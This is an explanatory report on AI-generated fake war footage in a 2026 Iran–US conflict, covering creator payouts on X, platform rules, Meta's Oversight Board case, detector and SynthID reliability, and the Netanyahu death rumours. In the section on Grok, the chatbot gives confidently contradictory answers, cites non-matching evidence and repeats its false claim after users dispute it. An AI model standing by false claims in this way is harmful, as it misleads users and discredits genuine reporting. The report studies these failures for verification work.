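X's Creator Revenue Sharing programme pays eligible accounts based on the views, likes, shares and comments their posts get. The media researcher Timothy Graham told BBC Verify that to qualify, an account must subscribe to X Premium and get five million organic impressions (displays of its posts that nobody paid to promote) within three months. X does not publish its rates or how many accounts are in the programme. Graham estimated that it might pay 8 to 12 dollars per million impressions from verified (blue-badge) users.

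| Verified-user impressions | Estimated payment |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $8 to $12 |
| 5 million | $40 to $60 |
| 20 million | $160 to $240 |
| 100 million | $800 to $1,200 |

The New York Times reported 20 million views for the fake video of Tel Aviv. But public view counts include everyone, and most people do not pay for a badge. If one viewer in ten did (a proportion chosen only for illustration), 20 million views would earn $16 to $24. The "sunk" carrier post, with 8 million views, could have earned at most $96, even if every viewer had a paid badge.

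Graham nevertheless called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for accounts in the programme. By his own estimate, that exaggerates what a single clip earns, but clips are also cheap to make. In October 2025, eight seconds of Sora 2 footage cost 80 cents, which a clip would earn back after 67,000 to 100,000 verified impressions. Reposting somebody else's clip costs nothing. Victoire Rio, who runs the technology policy group What To Fix, said that getting AI content onto social media could now be almost fully automated.

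Even so, an account would need 83 to 125 million verified impressions a month to earn $1,000. Cyabra's entire sample of pro-Iranian posts drew roughly 14 million views on X in eight days, which would have earned their posters no more than $170 combined. Running many accounts could bring in more, but each needs its own subscription and five million impressions. A few hundred dollars also buys much more in some countries than in others.

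Other income could change the sum more. The same clip can earn money on several platforms at once, and followers gained during the war can be used afterwards for advertising, shop links or fraud. Graham's rate might also be too low, since only X knows the real one. None of this refutes Bier, who was describing what the account owners wanted, because they could have been after money even if they never got it.

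Bier also published no sample or method for the 99 per cent figure. Only X could check which accounts belonged to the programme, and membership does not show why someone posted a video. X did not answer BBC Verify's questions about the programme. TikTok had more than seven times as many views as X in Cyabra's count, which payments from X cannot explain.

### X's rule of 3 March

On the day he gave that figure, Bier announced that users who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their payments for 90 days. Users who did it again would be permanently removed from the programme. X would find offenders through Community Notes and metadata or "other signals" from AI tools, as quoted in 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026). Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict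 videos from paid creators* reports that this was X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI.

The rule affects only payments to creators in the programme. X does not remove the video or suspend the account from the site. Creators who label their fake war videos can keep earning from them, even if other people repost the clips without the label, as happened with the AI notice on the Tel Aviv video. The rule covers only AI-generated videos, so it does not apply to fake satellite pictures, video game recordings such as the War Thunder clip with 7.3 million views, or old footage of real disasters, even if the captions are false.

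Detection is another weakness. Anyone can strip a file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture, before uploading it. Community Notes appear only when enough users with differing viewpoints rate them helpful, and Brookings found that the proportion of notes meeting that standard had fallen over time. A note may also appear after most viewers have seen the video.

Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, praised the policy as a "great complement" to Community Notes. About two weeks later, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, said the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). He cited an AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, posted by an account with a blue badge.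 The post had drawn more views than Bier's announcement.

Another premium account had posted an AI video of the Burj Khalifa in flames. Bier himself asked the owner to label it, but the owner ignored him, and the post stayed up and passed 2 million views. That is forty times the views on the post that fact-checkers had recorded, although the two posts may show different clips.

X did not say how many accounts it had stopped paying, and nobody seems to have measured the rule's effect since. X users were still passing off AI clips as new Iranian attacks in September and November, so the rule did not end the practice. Without figures from X, there is no way to tell whether the rule made paid accounts more careful.

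### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

In the first week of the war, BBC Verify asked Meta and TikTok whether they would also stop paying for unlabelled war fakes, but neither replied. TikTok also did not respond to The New York Times about Cyabra's findings, although most of the views were on TikTok. TikTok did remove 52 accounts behind a trend for AI-generated Iranian women in uniform, according to Particle News. YouTube does not appear to have announced a special rule for the war. By mid-April, the crying-soldier accounts that PolitiFact had raised with the platforms were gone.

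More is known about Meta's failings because a user appealed the Haifa video case to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board ruled on 10 March 2026, ten days into the new war. Six users had reported the post a total of nine times, but no one at Meta reviewed it. An automated system sent it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never checked it.

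When the board took up the case, Meta acknowledged in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that the video appeared to be one that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated. The company left it up on the grounds that it removes only misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with politics.

Meta did not add a label either. Its software could put the ordinary "AI Info" label on still images that carried the right metadata, but for video the company relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, which a page posing as a news outlet would not do. Only Meta's own policy staff could apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label, and they did not look at the post until the board had chosen the case. By then, they said, too much time had passed for a label to matter.

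The Oversight Board overruled Meta and said the video should have carried the "High Risk AI" label, but agreed that the post did not have to come down. Some members wanted Meta to do more than add a label, because its labels do not reduce how often its systems recommend a post. The board's questions about the page led Meta to investigate it. Meta found fake engagement and a false identity, and disabled three administrators' accounts, which removed the page and the video.

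The board also made seven recommendations, and Meta answered on 8 May. It refused to write separate rules for AI-generated content and said its existing procedures already covered another recommendation, to act against dangerous falsehoods in a crisis without waiting for outside partners. It said three more, on detection, watermarks and records of a file's origin, were partly in place. It was still considering whether it could use the high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for users who hide their use of AI. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the board's co-chair, Mansour (2026), called the refusal a missed opportunity and warned that Meta had left a few earlier recommendations "under assessment" for more than two years.

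### Governments that shared fakes

Iranian state outlets spread some fakes openly. The Tehran Times posted a picture on X of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar, which had almost a million views, according to the Reuters Institute. BBC Verify traced a Tehran Times fake to a photograph of the American base in Bahrain, so the two fakes may be the same picture, with the wrong country in the caption. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found that Iranian officials and state media also had more than two dozen premium accounts on X. X was apparently taking subscription money from them, possibly in breach of American sanctions.

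The White House mostly used real footage of strikes, cut together with clips from Call of Duty, Top Gun and SpongeBob. Such videos trivialise the attacks, but few viewers would mistake them for news. Trump's post about Kharg Island was different.

On 30 August, Trump posted an AI-generated video on Truth Social with the words "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" The island handled 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports before the war. The video shows a person in headphones looking out of an aircraft window at burning oil tanks and an exploding tanker. Wannenmacher's *KI-Video von Kharg Island* (2026), published by the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama, reports that the post had no AI label and that more than 16,000 users liked it.

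When Trump posted an AI-generated video of Iran's Kharg island, Reuters could not tell at first whether he was making a threat or announcing an attack. Several hours later, Stewart and Lawder (2026) wrote in *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* that there was no evidence of an attack on Kharg. American forces had struck that day for the first time since July, but their target was a group of rocket launchers on Larak, an island about 660 kilometres east of Kharg. The claim about Kharg was believable because the United States said it had bombed military sites there in March, and Trump had talked then of hitting the island again.

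Reuters' detection software and the three detectors used in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) rated the video as most likely synthetic. *Fact Check* also noted how calm the passenger looks above the explosions. Wannenmacher compared the fireball on the tanker, with its star-shaped rays, to a comic. Nobody has identified the video's maker. The head of Iran's state oil company called the post ridiculous and said work on the island was continuing as normal.

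Vice President JD Vance said that Trump "doesn't make announcements about military actions on social media" and was sending Iran a message. If so, the post was a threat presented as news, and readers could not tell that from the caption. Trump may also have confused Kharg with Larak. Shortly afterwards he posted a second AI-generated video, of missiles hitting a coastal oil plant.

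## Which checks settled the cases and which could mislead

The table covers seven of the best-known videos. For all except the one of the weeping Israeli soldiers, the evidence in the second column was enough by itself to show that the clip was not what people claimed.

| Video | Decisive evidence | Supporting evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "sunk" USS Abraham Lincoln | Deck markings unlike the real ship's | Fused aircraft; no footage from other angles | Whether it came from AI or a game |
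| The carrier fire by Nakroos | The maker's statement, six months before the war, that it was AI-generated | Hive score | How many people saw it |
| The ten-second Tel Aviv clip | An original upload with an AI notice | Warped cars and solar panels; detector scores | Which generator made it |
| The burning Burj Khalifa | Photographs of the undamaged tower; pedestrians who merge | Looping smoke; detector scores | Who made it |
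| The "F-15" of 3 April | Copies from before the first American fighter came down; a channel's simulation label | Tail fins of a different aircraft | Which game it came from |
| The crashed F-35 | SynthID in both picture and sound | Differences from photographs of the real jet; Hive score | Who made it |
| The weeping Israeli soldiers | No single item, though the nonsense lettering counts most | Vanishing flag patch; detector scores | Who made it and where it first appeared |

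Detector scores did not settle any of these seven cases. The detectors were mostly right, but fact-checkers had better evidence. Once they had found the Tel Aviv clip with its AI notice, the scores from four detectors added very little. In some lesser-known cases, such as the video of two parachuting airmen, a detector score was the only published evidence.

Some of the decisive evidence shows that an event did not happen, and some shows how a clip was made. Photographs of an intact Burj Khalifa rule out the fire but do not identify the tool used to make the video. SynthID shows that Google's software produced the fake F-35 wreck, but not whether Iran hit the real jet, which it probably did. A dated original upload can answer both questions, so source tracing was the most useful method overall. It works only if someone finds the original, and nobody found one for the clip of the weeping soldiers.

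### What a score of 98 per cent means

A score of 98 per cent would mean a 98 per cent chance that the clip is fake only if the developer had adjusted the scores against a collection of similar clips with a similar share of fakes. Fact-checkers at the same site have explained Hive's score differently. Malashenko called it a probability, while Payne, writing about the burning Burj Al Arab, said that a higher score meant more AI content. On either reading, the score is not the percentage of cases in which Hive is right.

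To interpret a positive result, a user needs to know how many fakes the detector catches, how many real clips it flags by mistake, and how common fakes are among the clips being checked. If *p* is the share of fakes, *t* the proportion of fakes that the detector flags and *f* the proportion of real clips that it flags, the chance that a flagged clip is fake is:

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of real clips, and that someone runs 2,000 clips through it:

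| | Half the clips are fake | A twentieth are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips in the collection | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fakes flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Real clips flagged by mistake | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged clip is fake | 95% | 49% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but most of the clips it flags in the second are real. Fact-checkers are usually closer to the first column because they pick clips that already look suspicious. Someone who runs a prime minister's official videos through a detector is probably closer to the second.

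### How detectors did in tests

Reposting is a serious problem for detectors because platforms compress a video again each time somebody uploads it. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan et al., 2026) measured the effect on 10,000 videos, about 70 per cent of them wholly or partly AI-generated. Much of the source footage showed crime, disasters, surveillance or war. The researchers imitated the compression used by six platforms, including X, TikTok and WhatsApp, and re-encoded each video between one and 20 times. With each detector set to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of real videos, none of the 18 tested caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes.

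They also compared the detectors' AUC on the same videos before and after compression. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. WaveRep, which caught the most fakes at the 1 per cent setting, fell from 0.93 before compression to nearly 0.5 after five re-encodes. It looks for fine patterns that generators leave in the picture, and compression removes much of that detail to make files smaller.

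Another detector, D3, measures how a video changes from frame to frame. Its AUC was not very good, but it stayed near 0.69 however often the researchers re-encoded the videos. Its false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points on real videos with ordinary camera faults, such as hunting autofocus or grain in low light, which are common in phone videos of night attacks.

Some newer detectors use AI models that interpret both pictures and language. Two of the best missed more fakes when the videos showed war, crime, accidents or disasters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality and chaotic movement of such scenes, which also make real footage look rough. The 212 students and 13 specialists who judged 22 clips also did badly. They were right about 55 per cent of the time, no better than if they had called every clip fake.

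A second test, in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), included some of the commercial generators that ordinary users can buy. Nine generators were given the first frames of 1,830 real crisis videos and continued the scenes. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on older public collections, but averaged only 0.44 to 0.57 on the new videos. Human reviewers recognised 41 per cent of the Seedance 2.0 clips as AI-generated. A group of specially trained detectors caught an average of 46 per cent of the fakes, but only 1.4 per cent after simulated sharing on social media.

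These results seem hard to reconcile with the 99 per cent scores that Hive gave so many fakes of this war, but that may be because Liu and colleagues tested research programs, not Hive or Sightengine, on fakes that did not come from Veo or Sora. A commercial company may well have better training material. The published fact-checks are also a poor sample, since fact-checkers don't write about fakes that nobody recognises and seldom report how a detector scores real footage. The articles therefore show that Hive flagged many fakes, but not how often it misses fakes or flags real videos.

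*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) independently tested Hive and four other commercial detectors, though on still pictures. The test, done for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used 15 authentic pictures connected with the war. ScamAI wrongly flagged six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. That is a good result, but the sample is very small. A detector that wrongly flagged one real picture in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 15 right.

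The team then used AI tools to alter the same pictures. Sightengine detected only five of the 15 versions whose meaning had been drastically changed, while AI or Not detected all of them. When the edits only improved the lighting and blurred the background, ScamAI flagged 93 per cent of the pictures, while Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27 per cent. The companies evidently draw the line between an edited photograph and an AI-generated one in different places. The detectors gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 pictures.

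A detector's score is most useful for deciding which clips deserve more work. Wannenmacher, for example, treated the agreement of three detectors on Trump's Kharg Island video as an indication, not proof. It helps to test the earliest and sharpest copy. Detectors can also misclassify other kinds of material, such as the game recording that Hive scored at 88.5 per cent.

### What a watermark can prove

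A positive SynthID result is much stronger evidence than a high detector score, because ordinary camera footage should not contain the watermark. Checking for the watermark worked well alongside a visual comparison in the case of the fake satellite picture of the American naval base in Bahrain.

The Tehran Times published the picture as one half of a "before and after" pair that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) found that the site was the base in Manama, Bahrain, so the "Qatar" and "Bahrain" fakes were the same picture. The "before" half matched a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025. In the "after" half, buildings had changed shape, but the vehicles were parked in exactly the same places as before.

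On its own, BBC Verify's positive SynthID result could have meant only that someone had used a Google tool to sharpen a genuine new photograph. The vehicles rule that out, since they would hardly have been in the same spots a year later. Their positions also show which photograph the faker used, which SynthID cannot do.

Neither check shows that the base was unharmed. Iran had attacked it, and authentic satellite images published by The New York Times showed damage. The fake was harder to dismiss because it exaggerated a real attack. The Tehran Times post had more than 950,000 views when DW examined it on 29 March, and Taipei Times (2026) reported on 10 March that the picture had drawn millions of views.

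SynthID can't show how much of a picture AI generated. In April, Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared a watermarked aerial picture with satellite views of several American bases in Kuwait. None had the same layout of buildings, which suggested that AI had generated the whole scene.

A negative result is much less informative. Google's checker found no watermark in the burning-carrier video that Payne examined in March, although Hive rated it 100 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Payne noted that another company's tool could have made it. The Burj Al Arab video got the same two results. Its uploader had marked it on YouTube as "altered or synthetic content", a label that covers ordinary computer graphics as well as AI.

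The watermark can also get lost. EBU Spotlight (2026) warns that heavy compression or editing can defeat Google's checker, and found that the checker missed an AI-generated image when it was photographed on a screen. Some people have built tools that they say remove the watermark.

OpenAI has since adopted SynthID, so finding the watermark identifies a file's source less specifically than it did in March. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company began adding it to images on 19 May and extended it to audio on 31 July, but does not list video. Sora clips carry a visible watermark and metadata, but people can crop out the watermark and strip the metadata. If OpenAI's public checker finds no signal, the result is inconclusive.

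Other companies' detectors are patchy. After new rules on detecting AI content took effect in California and the European Union on 2 August 2026, the publication Indicator, working with the human rights organisation WITNESS, examined 13 companies whose products generate images, video or sound. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every test image its own AI had made.

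### When people asked Grok

Many X users asked Grok about the fake Tel Aviv clip, and it told them the clip was real. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) describes a similar mistake over a video of missiles falling like rain, which may or may not be the same clip. Grok gave wrong answers about that video in both English and Arabic. In English, it said the video showed Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date, while in Arabic it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

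Grok also rejected real footage of the bombed school in Minab. When an X user asked when and where a video from the scene was filmed, Grok replied that it showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that Grok, when asked for proof, linked to an NBC News report whose pictures looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok repeated that the two matched exactly, down to a silver car.

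Grok's answers to other users wrongly identified the footage as the bombing of a girls' school in Kabul in May 2021. Its later answers to some users correctly placed it in Minab. Chandra counted three incompatible answers within 24 hours, all worded confidently. By then, the journalist Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to a location in Minab and posted the coordinates on the day of the attack, so anyone could have checked.

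Users also wrongly accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other newsrooms of publishing a fake photograph of the destroyed school, relying on Grok's false claim that it was an old picture from Kabul. EBU quotes RTVE's fact-checkers, who found that Grok repeated the error for hours and called the news reports a hoax. Grok had relied on unsupported posts from disinformation accounts. ASL19 found that Grok also misidentified photographs of graves dug for the victims as being from Jakarta, Indonesia.

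Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok's answer about what a picture shows is a guess based partly on the wording of the question. This would explain why asking in another language could change the answer. He suggested using a chatbot for narrower tasks, such as reading visible signs or listing the vehicles in a frame, and then checking those details elsewhere.

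Other chatbots have the same problem as Grok. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, on videos from OpenAI's Sora without the visible watermark. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78 to 95 per cent of tests. The same caution applies to the opinions Gemini adds to its SynthID checks.

### The "six-fingered" prime minister

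Rumours of Benjamin Netanyahu's death began before the video that made them famous. On 9 March, social media users said that Iranian missiles had killed his brother, and noticed that two American envoys had cancelled a visit to Israel. Two days later, Netanyahu missed a meeting of military officials. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traces how people combined such events with fakes. One fake video showed a man who resembled Netanyahu lying on rubble. It was probably AI-generated, because two rescue workers seemed to fuse and another vanished.

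On 12 March, Netanyahu gave his first press briefing of the war. An X user posted a still in which his right hand seemed to have an extra finger, and others concluded that the briefing was AI-generated and that he must be dead. Thompson (2026) explained in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* that the "finger" was a shadow on the side of his palm. PolitiFact and Snopes thought the bulge at the edge of his palm created the illusion. These explanations are compatible, and the full recording shows five fingers on each hand.

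Grok again gave conflicting answers, so users could find one to support either side. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok told some users the sixth finger was "a classic AI artifact". But IBTimes UK's *The Sixth Finger Theory* (2026) quotes a Grok reply saying that Netanyahu had five fingers like most people and that the angle was misleading.

On 13 March, people took a Sky News interview with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as another sign that Netanyahu was dead, because Bessent had left partway through to see Trump. A post that used the clip to announce Netanyahu's death drew 8.3 million views, although Bessent had returned and said that Trump was in great spirits. The same day, an account called "The Kremlin" published a fake statement in which Netanyahu's office said it was trying to contact him.

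Netanyahu answered on 15 March with a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumours, ordered coffee and held up both hands. Sceptics objected that the coffee did not spill, that his pocket seemed to jump and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok labelled this video a deepfake as well. Someone ran it through Hive and posted the result, a 96.9 per cent probability that it was AI-generated.

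The evidence that the video is authentic is very strong. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves to a September 2025 recording of the café, and the café published its own pictures of the visit. GetReal Security, a company co-founded by Hany Farid, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. Two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results, but found that the date on the screen was in 2026.

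BOOM also sent the video to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams used several kinds of detector, including ones that analyze lip movements, gaze and facial motion, and no team found significant evidence of manipulation. Chowdhury reports that some tools flagged the edge of the cup, which the experts attributed to its strong contrast with Netanyahu's jacket.

Hive's score probably came from the blurred background. The WITNESS experts thought somebody had filmed the video in a phone's portrait mode, which blurs everything behind the subject. Blachez and colleagues suspected a filter or a light edit. Hive did not answer their questions, so the exact cause is unconfirmed. The score is only slightly lower than the 98.3 per cent that Hive gave the fake Tel Aviv clip in one newsroom's test, so a user could not tell from the two scores which video was real.

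The café video did not end the rumours. On 16 March, Netanyahu posted another video, in which he talked to people outdoors. Viewers noticed that his ring seemed to disappear in some frames, and a Community Note on X cited this as evidence that the footage was fake. Chowdhury thought compression or dropped frames had almost certainly caused the effect. The next day, Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and assured him that they both had five fingers on each hand.

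Even a live broadcast did not convince everyone. On 19 March, an X user claimed that a shirt cuff that suddenly appeared during a speech was an AI error. Thompson (2026) pointed out in *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* that a jacket sleeve moves up when its wearer reaches forward. A monitoring company counted the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times across six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though that total would include posts denying the claim.

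### How fakes help people dismiss real footage

People can now dismiss a real video as fake without explaining how someone faked it, because it is widely known that AI can produce convincing war footage. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS, told Chowdhury that AI gives people "an instant alibi" when footage shows harm to civilians. Participants in the war could accuse opponents of using AI, spread AI content themselves and still demand that viewers trust their own pictures.

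Netanyahu's side had contributed to this mistrust with the video that used an AI-generated voice to make him appear to speak Farsi. Viewers who knew about it had some reason to check his later videos, but not to ignore the results. The Iranian embassy in Austria used an AI-generated schoolbag to publicise the deaths in Minab. The attack was real, but the fake gave anyone who wanted to deny it something to cite.

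The errors that viewers have learned to look for in fakes also occur in genuine footage. A flag patch vanished from one of the weeping soldiers, and a ring seemed to vanish from Netanyahu's finger, but only the soldiers' video was AI-generated. The soldiers' patch also carried nonsense lettering, and no other record of the scene has turned up. Other people's photographs, a recognisable café and later public appearances supported Netanyahu's video. A suspected artefact should therefore count as evidence of a fake only if it is still visible in the sharpest available copy and fits the other evidence about the event.

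DW examined a fake video of Dubai airport on fire in which an aircraft seemed to have an extra wing, an error that compression does not cause. DW also noted that nobody in the video was filming with a phone. This is much easier to explain away than the wing, because it is odd but quite possible at a real fire.

Tal Hagin, the Israeli analyst, told Chowdhury that people often start with a conclusion and, when someone disproves one clue, move on to another. He wants stronger proof before calling a video AI-generated if it comes from an official government account than if it is a random TikTok clip. This follows the same reasoning as the worked example, since far fewer official videos are wholly invented. That doesn't make governments trustworthy, as Trump's Kharg Island post shows.

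An X account also accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of the crowds in Tehran after Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader, but Tuquero reported that a photojournalist had taken it. WITNESS now helps human rights groups authenticate footage before anyone challenges it, which takes time they could otherwise spend documenting attacks.

### How fast the checks came and whom they reached

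Fact-checkers were often quick. The "sunk" carrier post appeared on 1 March, and PolitiFact recorded 8 million views by midday the next day. PolitiFact published its check of Netanyahu's fingers on 13 March, a day after the briefing, and its check of the fake rescue photographs on 6 April, a day after Trump announced the second rescue. DW debunked a clip of a collapsing Tel Aviv building on the war's fifth day, when the clip had more than 1 million views.

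The Burj Khalifa video was on X by 2 March. BBC Verify described it within about five days, but by then it had drawn tens of millions of views. The same report covered the Bahrain satellite picture, which began circulating on the second day of the war. Chu's article of 19 March recorded more than 1.6 million views of the weeping Israeli soldiers, but we can't work out the delay without the date of the first post.

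In several cases the decisive evidence predated the viral post, by a day for the Tel Aviv clip and five weeks for the "F-15" simulation. Finding it could take hours or days, much longer than reposting the video.

There is very little evidence on whether corrections reached the people who had seen the false claims. Grok eventually gave some users the right answer about Minab, but a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) complained, without giving figures, that the correction did not go viral while the original error kept circulating. Ismail's Tel Aviv post had about 3.8 million views when Alt News recorded it and 4 million when JTA reported his admission that it might not be real, so most of its viewers had probably seen it before he admitted this.

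The copies made this harder, because someone who watched the Tel Aviv clip on TikTok might not see a Community Note on X or a fact-checking site's article. The platforms could compare the accounts that saw a fake with those that later saw a correction, but none appears to have published such figures for this war.
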